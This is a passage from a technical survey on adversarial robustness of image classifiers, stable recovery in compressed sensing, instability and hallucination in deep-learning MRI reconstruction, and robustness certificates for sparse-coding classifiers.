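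More recent evidence again points to directions outside the data. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) estimates the dimension of the set of inputs that a trained model assigns to a class. Across a range of CIFAR-10 models, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, although none had been trained to lower the dimension. Robust ImageNet models showed a similar pattern. Even for the most robust CIFAR-10 models, the dimension was about 250 by one estimate and 150 by another, compared with 10 and 24 for natural images. These models therefore assign to a class many inputs that vary in ways natural images do not. The link between dimension and robustness is a correlation, so it does not establish that lowering the dimension would make a model robust.

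### When the output changes too little

A classifier can also fail by ignoring a change that matters. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call an input an invariance-based adversarial example if its true class has changed but the network's output has not. To find such inputs, they built a network that can be inverted exactly. Its output has as many coordinates as the image. The first 1,000 are the ImageNet class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the scores of one image with the remaining coordinates of another and ran the network backwards.

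The resulting images looked like the second image but had exactly the scores of the first. The network was about as accurate as some common ones, with an ImageNet error of 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for an 18-layer residual network and 24.7% for a 50-layer one. Jacobsen and colleagues obtained similar results, with approximately equal scores, on a standard 152-layer network by optimising the image directly. The invertible network loses no information about its input, but its decision uses so little of that information that one can completely replace the visible content without changing the scores. A guarantee that the hidden layers keep inputs apart therefore does not protect against this failure either.

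Some invariance is unavoidable because the network reduces 150,528 input values to 1,000 scores. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the harmful part to the usual cross-entropy loss. Once the network can predict the training labels from a few features, this loss does little to make it use the others. They add a second classifier that tries to predict the class from the ignored coordinates, and train the network to make that impossible. They prove that the scores then contain all the information about the class, under assumptions about how the altered images differ from the training data.

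Making a network less sensitive to small changes can worsen this problem. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019), classifiers trained for robustness within a fixed distance were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows why a conflict can arise. Suppose the nearest input with a different true class is at distance $\varepsilon^*$ from an image, but some inputs further away still belong to the image's own class. A network that is robust only up to $\varepsilon^*$ may misclassify those further inputs, while one that is robust beyond $\varepsilon^*$ must misclassify the nearest input of the other class, so no single radius rules out both errors.

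Tramèr and colleagues tested this on an MNIST network by Huan Zhang and colleagues with a certified accuracy of 87% when every pixel may change by up to 0.4 of its range. They altered digits within this limit so that people would see a different digit, and asked 40 people to label the results. On 100 automatically altered digits, the network's answer matched the original label 96% of the time but matched the people's label only 63% of the time. On 50 digits altered by hand, it matched the people's label 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The certificate is mathematically correct, but under its definition, the original label is the right answer for every image within the limit, including those that now show another digit.

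An undefended network did better on such examples. Among the digits that people labelled differently after automatic changes within a limit of 0.3, the undefended network gave the new label for 33%, while a network trained on attacks of that size gave it for none. The sample is small, because people changed their label for only about a fifth of the 100 digits. Combining the training attacks with small rotations and shifts of the digits helped, but networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended one.

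The conflict concerns the network's final decisions, but its scores can behave differently. Tramèr and colleagues cite Engstrom and colleagues, who found that it is easy to construct two images of different classes with nearly equal scores for an ordinary network but hard for a robustly trained one. Robust training can therefore make the scores reflect more of the image's content while also making the label too stable within a fixed radius.

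A distance that always ranks images of the same class as closer than images of other classes would remove the conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification problem, since comparing any new image with labelled examples would then classify it correctly. On ImageNet, current certified radii are too small for the conflict to matter much. In one example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple takes a Euclidean change of 19, while LipNeXt's largest reported radius is 1. On MNIST, however, even networks trained against pixel changes of less than 0.1 were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended networks.

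## Stable recovery and the sensitivity of reconstruction

An ImageNet classifier can give two very different photographs identical scores and still be accurate, but nobody could reconstruct either photograph from those scores. Reconstruction needs a lower bound on how far the outputs of different inputs separate, and the upper bound on expansion that makes a classifier robust does not provide one. Compressed sensing has the best-developed theory of such lower bounds.

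### The stable recovery theorem

A signal $x$ with $n$ entries produces $m$ noisy measurements $y=Ax+e$, where the noise $e$ has length at most $\varepsilon$. The standard method picks the signal with the smallest sum of absolute entries, $\|x\|_1$, among all signals whose measurements lie within $\varepsilon$ of $y$. This is a convex problem and can be solved efficiently, whereas finding the signal with the fewest nonzero entries is NP-hard.

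Candès, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, bounded the error of this method. Let $\delta_s$ be the smallest constant for which $A$ has the restricted isometry property at sparsity $s$, and let $x_s$ be the signal with all but its $s$ largest entries set to zero. If $\delta_{3s}+3\delta_{4s}<2$, the reconstruction $\hat x$ satisfies

$$\|\hat x-x\|\;\le\;C_1\,\varepsilon\;+\;C_2\,\frac{\|x-x_s\|_1}{\sqrt s}.$$

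For $\delta_{4s}=1/5$, the constants are about 12.04 and 8.77. If the signal has at most $s$ nonzero entries, the second term vanishes and the first constant falls to 8.82. The theorem holds for every signal and every noise vector of the stated size, including adversarial noise.

The second term accounts for the signal not being exactly sparse, and it is small when the signal's sorted entries decay quickly. If the $k$-th largest entry is $1/k^2$ and $s=100$, the omitted entries add up to about 0.01, so the term is about 0.009. Quadrupling $s$ divides the term by eight.

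The proof uses the lower bound in the restricted isometry property. Both $x$ and $\hat x$ fit the record to within $\varepsilon$, so $\|A(\hat x-x)\|$ is at most $2\varepsilon$. Since $\|\hat x\|_1$ is no larger than $\|x\|_1$, the absolute values of the entries of $\hat x-x$ outside the support of a sparse $x$ sum to no more than those inside it. The difference is therefore concentrated on few entries, and for such vectors the lower bound guarantees that $A$ preserves at least a fraction $c$ of the length. The error is then at most $2\varepsilon/c$, where $c$ is about 0.23 for $\delta_{4s}=1/5$.

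A decoder can be stable only if sparse signals that are far apart have measurements that are also sufficiently far apart. If two sparse signals are 1 apart but their measurements are only 0.001 apart, noise of length 0.0005 can give both signals the same noisy measurements. Any decoder will then be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them, which is a thousand times the length of the noise.

The proof also uses the upper bound in the isometry property to limit the combined effect of many small entries. The efficient algorithm requires this bound, though an exhaustive search over sparse signals could do without it. Candès and colleagues add that an error proportional to the noise is the best one can hope for, since even a decoder given the locations of the nonzero entries in advance could not do fundamentally better.

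The guarantee is much weaker for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which measures Fourier coefficients instead of random Gaussian combinations. For a random selection of these coefficients, the paper guarantees recovery only when $s\le C\,m/(\log n)^6$. For an image of 320 by 320 pixels, $(\log n)^6$ is about 2.4 million, so the guarantee is empty unless $C$ is very large. Later proofs lowered the power of the logarithm, but even classical methods worked much better in practice than the theory guaranteed.

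### Recovering the input of a random layer

In Theorem 2 of their paper on random Gaussian weights, Giryes and colleagues state that some algorithm can reconstruct the input of a layer from its output with an error of order $\omega(K)/\sqrt m$, where $\omega(K)$ is the Gaussian mean width of the data and $m$ the number of neurons. The theorem covers one layer with random weights, and inputs of length 1 from a known set $K$. It has no noise term, so it is weaker than a stable recovery theorem in compressed sensing.

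The proof consists of a citation to a theorem in Plan and Vershynin's *Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression* (2012). Their decoder uses only the signs of the measurements, which show which neurons are active. For a single signal, fixed before the weights are drawn, they bound the squared error by a multiple of $\omega(K)/\sqrt m$, so the bound on the error itself shrinks only as the square root of that quantity. The theorem that Giryes and colleagues cite covers all signals at once and gives an even weaker bound. The table compares the widths needed for an error of 0.1 on ten-dimensional data, leaving out constants and logarithms.

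| Guarantee | Order of the error | Neurons for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 2 as stated | $\omega/\sqrt m$ | 3,800 |
| Signs only, one fixed signal | $(\omega/\sqrt m)^{1/2}$ | 380,000 |
| Signs only, all signals at once | $(\omega/\sqrt m)^{1/6}$ | 38 trillion |

For the case that $K$ is a cone, meaning that it contains every positive multiple of its points, Giryes and colleagues also mention *High-dimensional estimation with geometric constraints* by Plan, Vershynin and Yudovina (2014), who do obtain the stated rate, on average and for a fixed signal. For more general sets, Plan and colleagues prove only the square-root rate, and they note that this can be the true rate.

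For ReLU layers, however, one can obtain the stated rate another way, because the output contains more than signs. An active neuron outputs $w\cdot x$ exactly, and about half of the neurons are active. For a fixed $x$, knowing that a neuron is active determines only the sign of its random row $w$, and this sign does not affect $|w\cdot z|$ for any vector $z$. The active rows therefore measure distances as a Gaussian matrix with $m/2$ rows would. A lemma that Plan and Vershynin use in the same paper implies that two points of $K$ can have the same measurements under such a matrix only if they are within about $7\,\omega(K)/\sqrt m$ of each other, apart from a small term for the chance of failure. Any point of $K$ that reproduces the active outputs is therefore a good reconstruction of $x$.

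Even the 3,800 neurons in the table are far more than simple data require. If the inputs lie in a known ten-dimensional subspace, ten active neurons give ten linear equations in ten unknowns, and the solution is exact. A layer of 40 neurons almost always has at least ten active.

These recovery guarantees don't help with the last layer of a classifier. With ten class scores and ten-dimensional data, $\omega(K)/\sqrt m$ is about 2, the largest possible distance between two unit vectors, so the bound gives no information. Giryes and colleagues acknowledge this in their introduction, where they require the output dimension to grow in proportion to the dimension of the data. They later conclude that an algorithm can recover the input of a whole network from its output, but this can hold only if every layer remains wide enough.

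Depth also makes recovery more sensitive. With weights scaled to offset the ReLU, the corrected embedding theorem guarantees that a layer keeps at least 71% of each distance, up to an additive error. Over 16 layers the guaranteed fraction falls to 1/256, so a decoder might amplify an error in the output 256 times. Under the angle formula, 16 layers shrink the distance between perpendicular inputs by a factor of only about 3.7, and the distance between inputs 10° apart by much less.

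### Inverting trained networks

Giryes and colleagues present Theorem 2 as a theoretical justification for an experiment in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014). Mahendran and Vedaldi recorded the output of a layer of a trained AlexNet for a photograph, then used gradient descent, starting from random noise, to search for an image with the same output. The search penalised the mismatch between the outputs, as well as extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which are both rare in natural images.

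The first few layers were almost invertible. Reconstructions from all the convolutional layers looked like the original photograph, though they became fuzzier with depth. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers contained similar parts in a different arrangement. The reconstruction of a flamingo photograph, for example, showed several flamingos or parts of flamingos at different positions and sizes.

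Mahendran and Vedaldi measured reconstruction error in the layer's output, not in the image. They divided the mismatch by the average distance between the outputs of different photographs. On this scale the last layer's error was 8.5%, among the lowest of any layer, although that layer preserves the least information about the image. The search could adjust more than 150,000 pixel values to match 1,000 scores, so a good match is weak evidence that the image was recovered. Five reconstructions from the scores of one photograph were quite different but practically equivalent for the network.

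These results agree with the theory where it applies. The early layers have many outputs and keep images apart, while the last layer has few and merges them. But the network had trained weights, convolutions, pooling and normalisation, none of which Theorem 2 covers. The experiment also shows how much a decoder depends on prior information about the network's inputs. When Mahendran and Vedaldi weakened the penalties on unnatural images, the reconstructions still produced nearly the same outputs as the original images but barely resembled photographs. The set $K$ has the same role in the theorem as these penalties.

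A decoder can also learn this knowledge from examples. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network to turn a layer's output back into an image. It recovered the colours and rough contours of a photograph even from the predicted class probabilities. Some of the detail in its output must come from the training images, since 1,000 probabilities cannot determine every pixel. Such detail is harmless in a study of what a network retains, but it could mislead a doctor reading a medical scan.

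### A generator in place of sparsity

Compressed sensing can use learned knowledge of images in place of sparsity. A generative model is a network $G$, trained on many examples of the kind of image wanted, that turns a short code $z$ of $k$ numbers into an image. In *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017) assume that the unknown signal lies on or near the range of $G$, the set of images $G$ can produce. They use gradient descent on $\|AG(z)-y\|^2$ to look for the code whose image best fits the measurements.

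This brings a Lipschitz constant directly into the recovery guarantee. Suppose that $G$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ and that codes have length at most $r$. For random Gaussian measurements, Bora and colleagues prove that

$$m\;\ge\;C\,k\log\frac{Lr}{\delta}$$

measurements are enough, with high probability, for an error of at most

$$6\min_{\|z\|\le r}\|G(z)-x\|\;+\;3\|e\|\;+\;2\delta,$$

plus twice the amount by which the search misses the best fit. The first term replaces the one for imperfect sparsity. It is six times the distance from the true signal to the nearest image that the generator can produce.

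The measurements still need a floor. The proof requires that, for any two images $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the range of $G$,

$$\|A(x_1-x_2)\|\;\ge\;\gamma\,\|x_1-x_2\|-\delta$$

for some $\gamma>0$. The slack $\delta$ is there because a Lipschitz generator may behave in complicated ways at very small scales, where no single matrix could preserve every distance. The generator itself needs no floor. If two codes produce the same image, either of them will do, since the aim is to recover the image.

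The constant $L$ matters only because it limits the number of distinguishable images. About $(4Lr/\delta)^k$ balls of radius $\delta/L$ cover the codes, and $G$ sends each of them into a ball of radius $\delta$, so the same number of balls covers the images. A random matrix roughly preserves all distances within a finite set of points if the number of measurements exceeds a multiple of the logarithm of the number of points. For the centers of these balls, a multiple of $k\log(4Lr/\delta)$ measurements is therefore enough.

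Because $L$ appears inside a logarithm, even a very loose bound on it adds relatively few measurements. With a code of $k=100$ numbers, length up to $r=10$ and $\delta=0.01$, the quantity $k\log(Lr/\delta)$ is about 1,380 for $L=1{,}000$ and about 2,070 for $L=1{,}000{,}000$, so a thousandfold increase in $L$ raises the number of measurements by half. The product of layer norms would be good enough here, even though it enormously overestimates Lipschitz constants. Overestimating $L$ by a factor of a million adds about 14 measurements per code number, times the constant $C$, but would make a certified radius a million times too small.

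For ReLU generators, the number of measurements need not depend on $L$. The range of a $d$-layer ReLU network consists of flat $k$-dimensional pieces, and the logarithm of their number is at most of order $kd\log n$. Bora and colleagues show that on the order of $kd\log n$ measurements are enough, whatever the size of the weights.

The dependence on $k$ and $L$ cannot be improved in general. In *Lower Bounds for Compressed Sensing with Generative Models* (2019), Akshay Kamath, Sushrut Karmalkar and Eric Price constructed generators with Lipschitz constant $L$ for which any method needs on the order of $k\log L$ linear measurements. They also built a small ReLU generator whose range contains every $k$-sparse vector, so the classical theory of sparse signals is in a sense a special case of the theory for generative models.

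### What the generator cannot produce

In the experiments, the generator helped most when measurements were scarce. For 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, Bora and colleagues used a generator with a 20-number code and needed only 25 measurements to match the accuracy that Lasso, a standard sparse method, reached with 400. For photographs of faces with 12,288 values, a generator with a 100-number code produced reasonable faces from 500 measurements, while the sparse methods produced blurs.

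The generator's advantage over Lasso disappears as the number of measurements grows. On the digits, the generator's accuracy stopped improving after 100 measurements, and Lasso overtook it somewhere above 500. On the faces, Lasso overtook it at about 5,000. The generator can return only images in its range, so more measurements cannot reduce the error below the distance from the true image to that range.

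This distance made up most of the error. Even when given every pixel of a real face, the search returned an image with an error of 0.020 per pixel, compared with 0.028 from 500 measurements. For the digits, the errors were 0.005 and 0.009. When the unknown image came from the generator itself, very few measurements gave an almost perfect reconstruction. This result also suggests that gradient descent usually finds a good code, which the theorem assumes. Paul Hand and Vladislav Voroninski proved in 2017 that, for generators with random weights and layers that widen fast enough, the search has a direction of improvement everywhere except near the right code and one other point.

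An invertible generator can remove the range error because it has as many code numbers as pixels and can produce every image. *Instance-Optimal Compressed Sensing via Posterior Sampling* (2021) cites three experimental studies in which invertible models did better than low-dimensional ones. But the guarantee of Bora and colleagues is not useful for these models, because with $k=n$ it requires more measurements than there are pixels. Recovery has to rely on the generator making some images far more probable than others, so the argument no longer depends on the Lipschitz constant.

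### Networks trained to reconstruct

Many systems skip the search and train a network to turn measurements directly into an image. The main application is faster MRI, where the scanner records only a fraction of the Fourier coefficients and the network supplies the rest. Such a network is much faster than an iterative method and often gives sharper images, but ordinary training does not guarantee an error bound like that of Candès and colleagues.

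Vegard Antun and colleagues tested six reconstruction networks for MRI and computed tomography in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI* (2020). As in an attack on a classifier, they searched for a small change to the image that would alter the reconstruction as much as possible. For several networks, changes that were almost invisible in the original image caused severe artefacts in the reconstruction. They also added small details that were absent from the training data, such as letters or playing-card symbols, and some networks blurred or removed them. Some networks produced worse images when given more measurements than in training.

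A simple argument shows that part of this instability is unavoidable for any method that tries to recover too much. Nina Gottschling and colleagues developed it in *The troublesome kernel*, which they first posted in 2020. Let $G$ now be the reconstruction map, and suppose that it recovers two images $x$ and $x'$, each with an error of at most $\eta$. The two reconstructions are then at least $\|x-x'\|-2\eta$ apart, while the measurements differ by only $\|A(x-x')\|$. The Lipschitz constant of $G$ is therefore at least

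$$\frac{\|x-x'\|-2\eta}{\|A(x-x')\|}.$$

Suppose that $x'$ is the image $x$ with a small lesion added. If the lesion has norm 1 but changes the measurements by only 0.01, a network that recovers both images to within 0.1 must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 80. An error of 0.01 in the measurements can then make a lesion appear or disappear. The same argument applies to sparse methods. They avoid the problem only for signals sparse enough for the restricted isometry property, because the measurement matrix $A$ then never shrinks the difference between two such signals by much.

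A reconstruction network $G$, like a classifier, needs an upper bound on expansion to be robust. But an accurate $G$ can have such a bound only if the measurements $A$ satisfy a lower bound on the images in question. If a scanner barely records the relevant detail, no training method can make $G$ both accurate and robust.

### Experiments that found stable networks

Martin Genzel, Jan Macdonald and Maximilian März reached a more favourable conclusion in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks – Robustness Included?* (2020). They attacked networks for several reconstruction tasks, including recovery from Gaussian measurements and from real MRI data, and compared them with total-variation minimisation under attack, a classical method with proven stability for images with sparse edges. Standard networks with no special defence withstood random noise and optimised perturbations about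 as well as the classical method or better.

Mohammad Zalbagi Darestani, Akshay Chaudhari and Reinhard Heckel also compared networks with classical methods, in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (2021). They found that sparse methods and untrained networks were vulnerable to optimised perturbations too, and that methods with better overall image quality recovered small details better. Much of the apparent fragility of trained networks may reflect the difficulty of the task, and only comparing methods under the same attack can show this.

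How a network is trained also matters. Genzel and colleagues added random noise to the training measurements, and they warn that training on noiseless simulated data can make a network far less robust. A one-dimensional example shows why. Let a detail have strength $t$ with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the scanner record $0.01\,t$ plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The linear decoder with the smallest mean squared error multiplies the record by

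$$\frac{0.01}{0.0001+\sigma^2}.$$

Without noise in training, this factor is 100, so the decoder recovers the detail perfectly but amplifies any later error a hundredfold. With $\sigma=0.1$, the factor is 0.99, which makes the decoder stable, but it recovers only about 1% of the detail.

The example suggests that the experiments do not contradict the argument of Gottschling and colleagues. Their inequality applies to networks that recover details the measurements barely record. A network trained with noise learns to leave such details out, so it can be both stable and accurate on average. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the missing details are. Omitting a faint lesion adds almost nothing to the average error over all pixels, even though the scan may have been done to find it.

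### Details that nobody measured

Some image details do not affect the measurements. For example, an MRI scan that records a quarter of the Fourier coefficients produces the same measurements for two images that differ only in the other three quarters. If a network reconstructs the first image perfectly, it also returns that image when given the measurements of the second, including any details the second lacks. Researchers call such a false but realistic detail a hallucination.

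Stability does not prevent this. The two records are identical, so the false detail appears without any noise or attack, and it can appear even when the network's Lipschitz constant is small. A network that draws the same lesion in every scan has a Lipschitz constant of 0. A bound on sensitivity therefore protects a patient from errors in the measurements but not from errors in what the network has learned. Generative models carry the same risk, because everything they return looks plausible. The face generator of Bora and colleagues returns something like a face however few measurements it receives.

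Radiologists have seen hallucinations in competitive systems. In 2021, Matthew Muckley and colleagues reported on a public challenge in accelerated brain MRI. One entry's reconstruction showed a blood vessel that did not exist, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. Another added a bright line resembling a fluid-filled cleft and blurred the edge of a tumour-like mass. These reconstructions came from ordinary patient scans, which nobody had altered to deceive the networks.

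The 2025 version of *The troublesome kernel*, by Gottschling and colleagues, treats hallucination as a mathematical problem of its own. They prove that a method that performs too well on even a single image can wrongly transfer details from that image to another. They also prove that hallucinations and instabilities, where they occur, are not confined to rare inputs, and that standard training may encourage them. The reason is that training rewards a network for guessing unrecorded details that are common in the training images, and the guess is wrong for a patient who lacks those details.

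The concern extends beyond MRI. In the DREAM report, a 2025 position paper on nuclear medicine, Menghua Xia and colleagues describe the same risk in networks that enhance scans or correct them for motion. Brightness in these images represents biological activity, so a false bright spot can suggest disease even if the anatomy looks right. Xia and colleagues call for common definitions and dedicated tests for hallucinations, since measures of average image quality can miss a small false structure.

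One partial remedy is to produce several reconstructions instead of one. The method in *Instance-Optimal Compressed Sensing via Posterior Sampling* samples images according to their probability given the measurements and the generative model. If a lesion appears in some samples but not in others, the measurements do not determine whether it exists. Agreement among samples is weaker evidence, because every sample may include a structure that the training images rarely lacked, whether or not this patient has it.

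## Classifiers built on sparse coding

Stable recovery can make a classifier robust if the classifier works on a recovered code instead of the raw input. Suppose that every image combines a few patterns from a fixed list, and that very different combinations never look alike. A program that recovers the patterns and their strengths, which form the code, will find almost the same strengths after a small change to the image. A linear classifier that reads these strengths will therefore give almost the same scores. This is the closest working link between compressed sensing and robust classification, and it applies to ordinary networks because a ReLU layer performs a crude version of the recovery.

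### A ReLU layer as a thresholding step

The list of patterns is called a dictionary. It is a matrix $D$ whose columns all have length 1. Sparse coding represents an input $x$ as approximately $Dz$, where the code $z$ has few nonzero entries. The usual method, known as the Lasso or basis pursuit, picks the $z$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12\|x-Dz\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1.$$

The first term penalises a poor fit and the second penalises large entries.

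If the dictionary is the identity matrix, the solution moves each input value towards zero by $\lambda$ and sets values with magnitude below $\lambda$ to zero. With $\lambda=0.5$, the input $(2,\,0.1)$ has the code $(1.5,\,0)$. Changing the second input value by up to 0.4 does not change the code.

For codes without negative entries, this operation is a ReLU with a bias of $-\lambda$. With a general dictionary, the layer $\mathrm{ReLU}(D^\top x-\lambda)$ takes the inner product of the input with each column and applies the same threshold. The result is the exact non-negative code only if the columns are perpendicular. Otherwise, an input that consists of one column also has nonzero inner products with others, and the layer may wrongly activate them. Iterative algorithms correct this by subtracting the current code's reconstruction from the input and repeating the step.

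The mutual coherence $\mu$ of a dictionary is the largest absolute overlap between two different columns. High coherence makes codes unstable. For example, two columns with an overlap of 0.99 are about 8° apart, and the smallest singular value of the pair is $\sqrt{1-0.99}=0.1$. When both are active, a small change to the input can change the code by ten times as much.

### The layered model

Papyan, Romano and Elad (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding*, extend the idea to deep networks. They assume that the image has a sparse code $\Gamma_1$ under a first dictionary, that $\Gamma_1$ itself has a sparse code $\Gamma_2$ under a second, and so on:

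$$x=D_1\Gamma_1,\qquad \Gamma_1=D_2\Gamma_2,\qquad\dots$$

Estimating these codes in sequence, with one thresholding step for each, is exactly what a convolutional ReLU network computes. The filters are the dictionary columns, the biases are the thresholds, and the activations are estimates of codes that exist independently of the network. Requiring the codes to be non-negative does not reduce generality, because one can add the negative of every column to the dictionary.

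A sparse code is useful only if the input determines it. Classical theory guarantees that a code is the unique sparsest one if it has fewer than $\tfrac12(1+1/\mu)$ nonzero entries, where $\mu$ is the mutual coherence of the dictionary. This limit is far too strict for a whole image, so Papyan and colleagues count only the coefficients whose filters touch a given patch, which allows a larger image to have more nonzero coefficients in total. *Convergence Analysis for Deep Sparse Coding via Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) proves uniqueness for layered codes without requiring the dictionaries to be convolutional. Low coherence is still essential, and the robustness guarantees require it at every layer (*Reframing Neural Networks*, 2021).

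### From stable codes to stable labels

Romano, Aberdam and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures*, add a linear classifier with weights $w$ on top of the code. Let $f$ be its score, whose sign is the label, and suppose the true code has $k$ nonzero entries. An attacker changes the input by at most $\varepsilon$, and a solver returns a $k$-sparse code that fits the altered input to within $\varepsilon$. If $D$ has the restricted isometry property with constant $\delta_{2k}$, the argument for stable recovery shows that this code differs from the true one by at most $2\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-\delta_{2k}}$. The score changes by at most $\|w\|$ times as much, so the label stays the same if

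$$\varepsilon<\frac{|f|}{\|w\|}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{1-\delta_{2k}}}{2}.$$

The first factor is the distance from the code to the decision boundary. The isometry constant is hard to compute, but it is at most $(2k-1)\mu$. If the code has $k = 4$ nonzero entries and the coherence $\mu$ is 0.054, the classifier tolerates a perturbation of 39% of the distance to the boundary.

This theorem assumes a solver that finds the sparsest code, which is NP-hard in general. Romano and colleagues also analyse the single thresholding step of an ordinary network, and its guarantee is much weaker. Even on a clean input, the threshold $\beta$ shrinks every active entry and the overlaps between columns disturb it. If the largest entry has size $\Gamma_{\max}$, the bound on the code's error is

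$$\sqrt k\,\big(\varepsilon+(k-1)\mu\,\Gamma_{\max}+\beta\big),$$

which does not vanish when $\varepsilon=0$.

They tested both methods on simulated signals with four nonzero entries between 1 and 2, using a classifier with $\|w\|=1$ and scores of at least 1. With 150 columns in 100 dimensions, the guarantee for thresholding was zero. No dictionary of this size could improve it, because any 150 columns in 100 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.058. The theorem then requires a threshold above 0.46, which makes the error bound about 1.6 even for a clean input, more than the minimum score of 1. Basis pursuit has an error proportional to the noise, at most $7.5\,\varepsilon$ in each entry. Its guarantee here covers perturbations up to 1/30, about 1% of a typical signal's length, provided that the coherence is at most 1/11. Basis pursuit was also clearly more robust in the simulated attacks.

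### Real filters and the coherence condition

Romano and colleagues repeated the comparison on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On all three datasets, networks with basis pursuit layers were more robust than ordinary networks with the same number of filters. The attack took a single step along the signs of the gradient, so a stronger attack might narrow the difference. The experiment also does not test the theorems, because each network learned its own filters and, as Romano and colleagues acknowledge, real images violate some of the assumptions.

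The MNIST network is far from meeting these conditions. Its first layer applies 64 filters of 6 by 6 pixels at every second position in each direction, which gives 16 coefficients per pixel. A column's squared overlaps with all columns, itself included, therefore add up to at least 16 on average, and at most 1,599 other columns can contribute. The coherence $\mu$ is then at least $\sqrt{15/1599}\approx0.097$, whatever filters the network learns. The basis pursuit theorem allows at most $\tfrac13(1+1/\mu)$ nonzero coefficients around each patch, so no more than three of the 1,600. Ordinary trained networks have far denser activations.

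Errors also accumulate across layers. In the bound for layered basis pursuit, each layer multiplies the noise by 7.5 and by the square root of the number of nonzero entries per patch. With four such entries, the factor is 15 per layer and 3,375 after three layers. An orthogonal layer followed by a ReLU multiplies a disturbance by at most 1 for any data.

Treating the product $D_1D_2\cdots D_K$ as a single dictionary avoids the accumulation. *Convergence Analysis for Deep Sparse Coding via Convolutional Neural Networks* describes this approach, which solves for the deepest code first and then multiplies by the dictionaries to obtain the earlier ones. The product must then satisfy the coherence condition, which low coherence in each layer does not guarantee.

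Romano and colleagues present their theory as an explanation for the robustness of Parseval networks, whose orthogonality penalty reduces the average coherence. But the penalty also limits each layer's spectral norm, which alone can explain the robustness without appealing to sparsity.

### The encoder gap

In *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020) measure how far the unused columns are from becoming active for each input, without assuming that images follow a sparse model. Let $r=x-Dz$ be the residual, the part of the input that the Lasso code does not explain. At the optimum, the overlap $d_i\cdot r$ has absolute value $\lambda$ for every active column $d_i$ and at most $\lambda$ for every inactive one. The slack of column $i$ is $\lambda-|d_i\cdot r|$. The encoder gap $\tau_s$ is the $(s+1)$-th smallest slack, so all but $s$ columns have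 a slack of at least $\tau_s$. In the identity example, the residual is $(0.5,\,0.1)$ and the slacks are 0 and 0.4, so $\tau_1=0.4$.

An attacker who moves the input by less than $\tau_s/2$ cannot activate any of these other columns. A perturbation of length $\nu$ changes the residual both directly and through the reconstruction $Dz$, which moves by at most $\nu$, so the overlap of any column with the residual changes by at most $2\nu$. The active set can still change, because an active column may become inactive and, if $s$ exceeds the number of active columns, a spare one may become active.

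The factor of two is unnecessary. The Lasso residual is the point nearest to $x$ in the set of vectors whose inner product with every column is at most $\lambda$ in absolute value. This set is convex, and projecting two points onto a convex set never moves them further apart. Perturbing $x$ by at most $\nu$ therefore moves the residual by at most $\nu$, so $\nu<\tau_s$ is sufficient. In the identity example, this gives the exact answer, 0.4.

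Since the codes before and after the attack use the same $s$ columns at most, their difference is $s$-sparse. With an isometry constant $\eta_s$, it has length at most $\nu/\sqrt{1-\eta_s}$. The certificate of Sulam and colleagues follows:

$$\nu\le\min\left\{\frac{\tau_s}{2},\ \frac{\Delta\sqrt{1-\eta_s}}{c_W}\right\},$$

where $\Delta$ is the score gap and $c_W$ is the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. This is the ordinary Lipschitz certificate with a local constant, valid inside a ball whose radius depends on the encoder gap.

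A larger $s$ increases the encoder gap but weakens the lower bound on distances. Coherence gives $\eta_s\le(s-1)\mu$, so for a dictionary with $\mu=0.054$ the certificate based on this bound gives no guarantee at $s=20$. The paper uses the largest total overlap between one column and $s-1$ others, which gives a somewhat tighter bound and is also easy to compute. Unlike the theorems about layered codes, the certificate depends only on quantities that one can check for a given input.

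The paper also argues that nearly sparse signals have a large encoder gap, but its derivation leaves out the noise and counts the overlap with only one active column when there can be several. For signals with $k$ active columns, noise of length $\nu$ and $\lambda=4\nu$, the paper gives a gap of at least $(4-7.5\mu)\nu$. The corrected bound is $(3-7.5k\mu)\nu$. For $k=4$ and $\mu=0.054$, it is $1.4\nu$ instead of $3.6\nu$.

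The measured gaps are more encouraging than either bound. Sulam and colleagues found positive gaps for MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 images and simulated signals. The simulated signals had 100 dimensions and used 15 of the dictionary's 120 columns, whereas the coherence condition behind the derivation allows at most eight active columns for any dictionary of that size.

### What the gap adds to a Lipschitz bound

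On 200 MNIST test digits, the certified accuracy was comparable to that of randomised smoothing. Unlike smoothing, the new certificate is deterministic and takes little computation. But no slack exceeds $\lambda$, so the certified radius cannot exceed $\lambda/2$, which was 0.1 for one model and 0.15 for the other. The theory assumes inputs of length at most 1, and an MNIST digit has a length of about 9 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. If the digits were scaled to length 1, the larger limit corresponds to about 1.4 in the original pixel units. This is below 1.58, a radius at which researchers test Lipschitz-based networks on MNIST. Removing the factor of two would double the limit. Increasing $\lambda$ also raises it, but makes the code less detailed and lowers accuracy.

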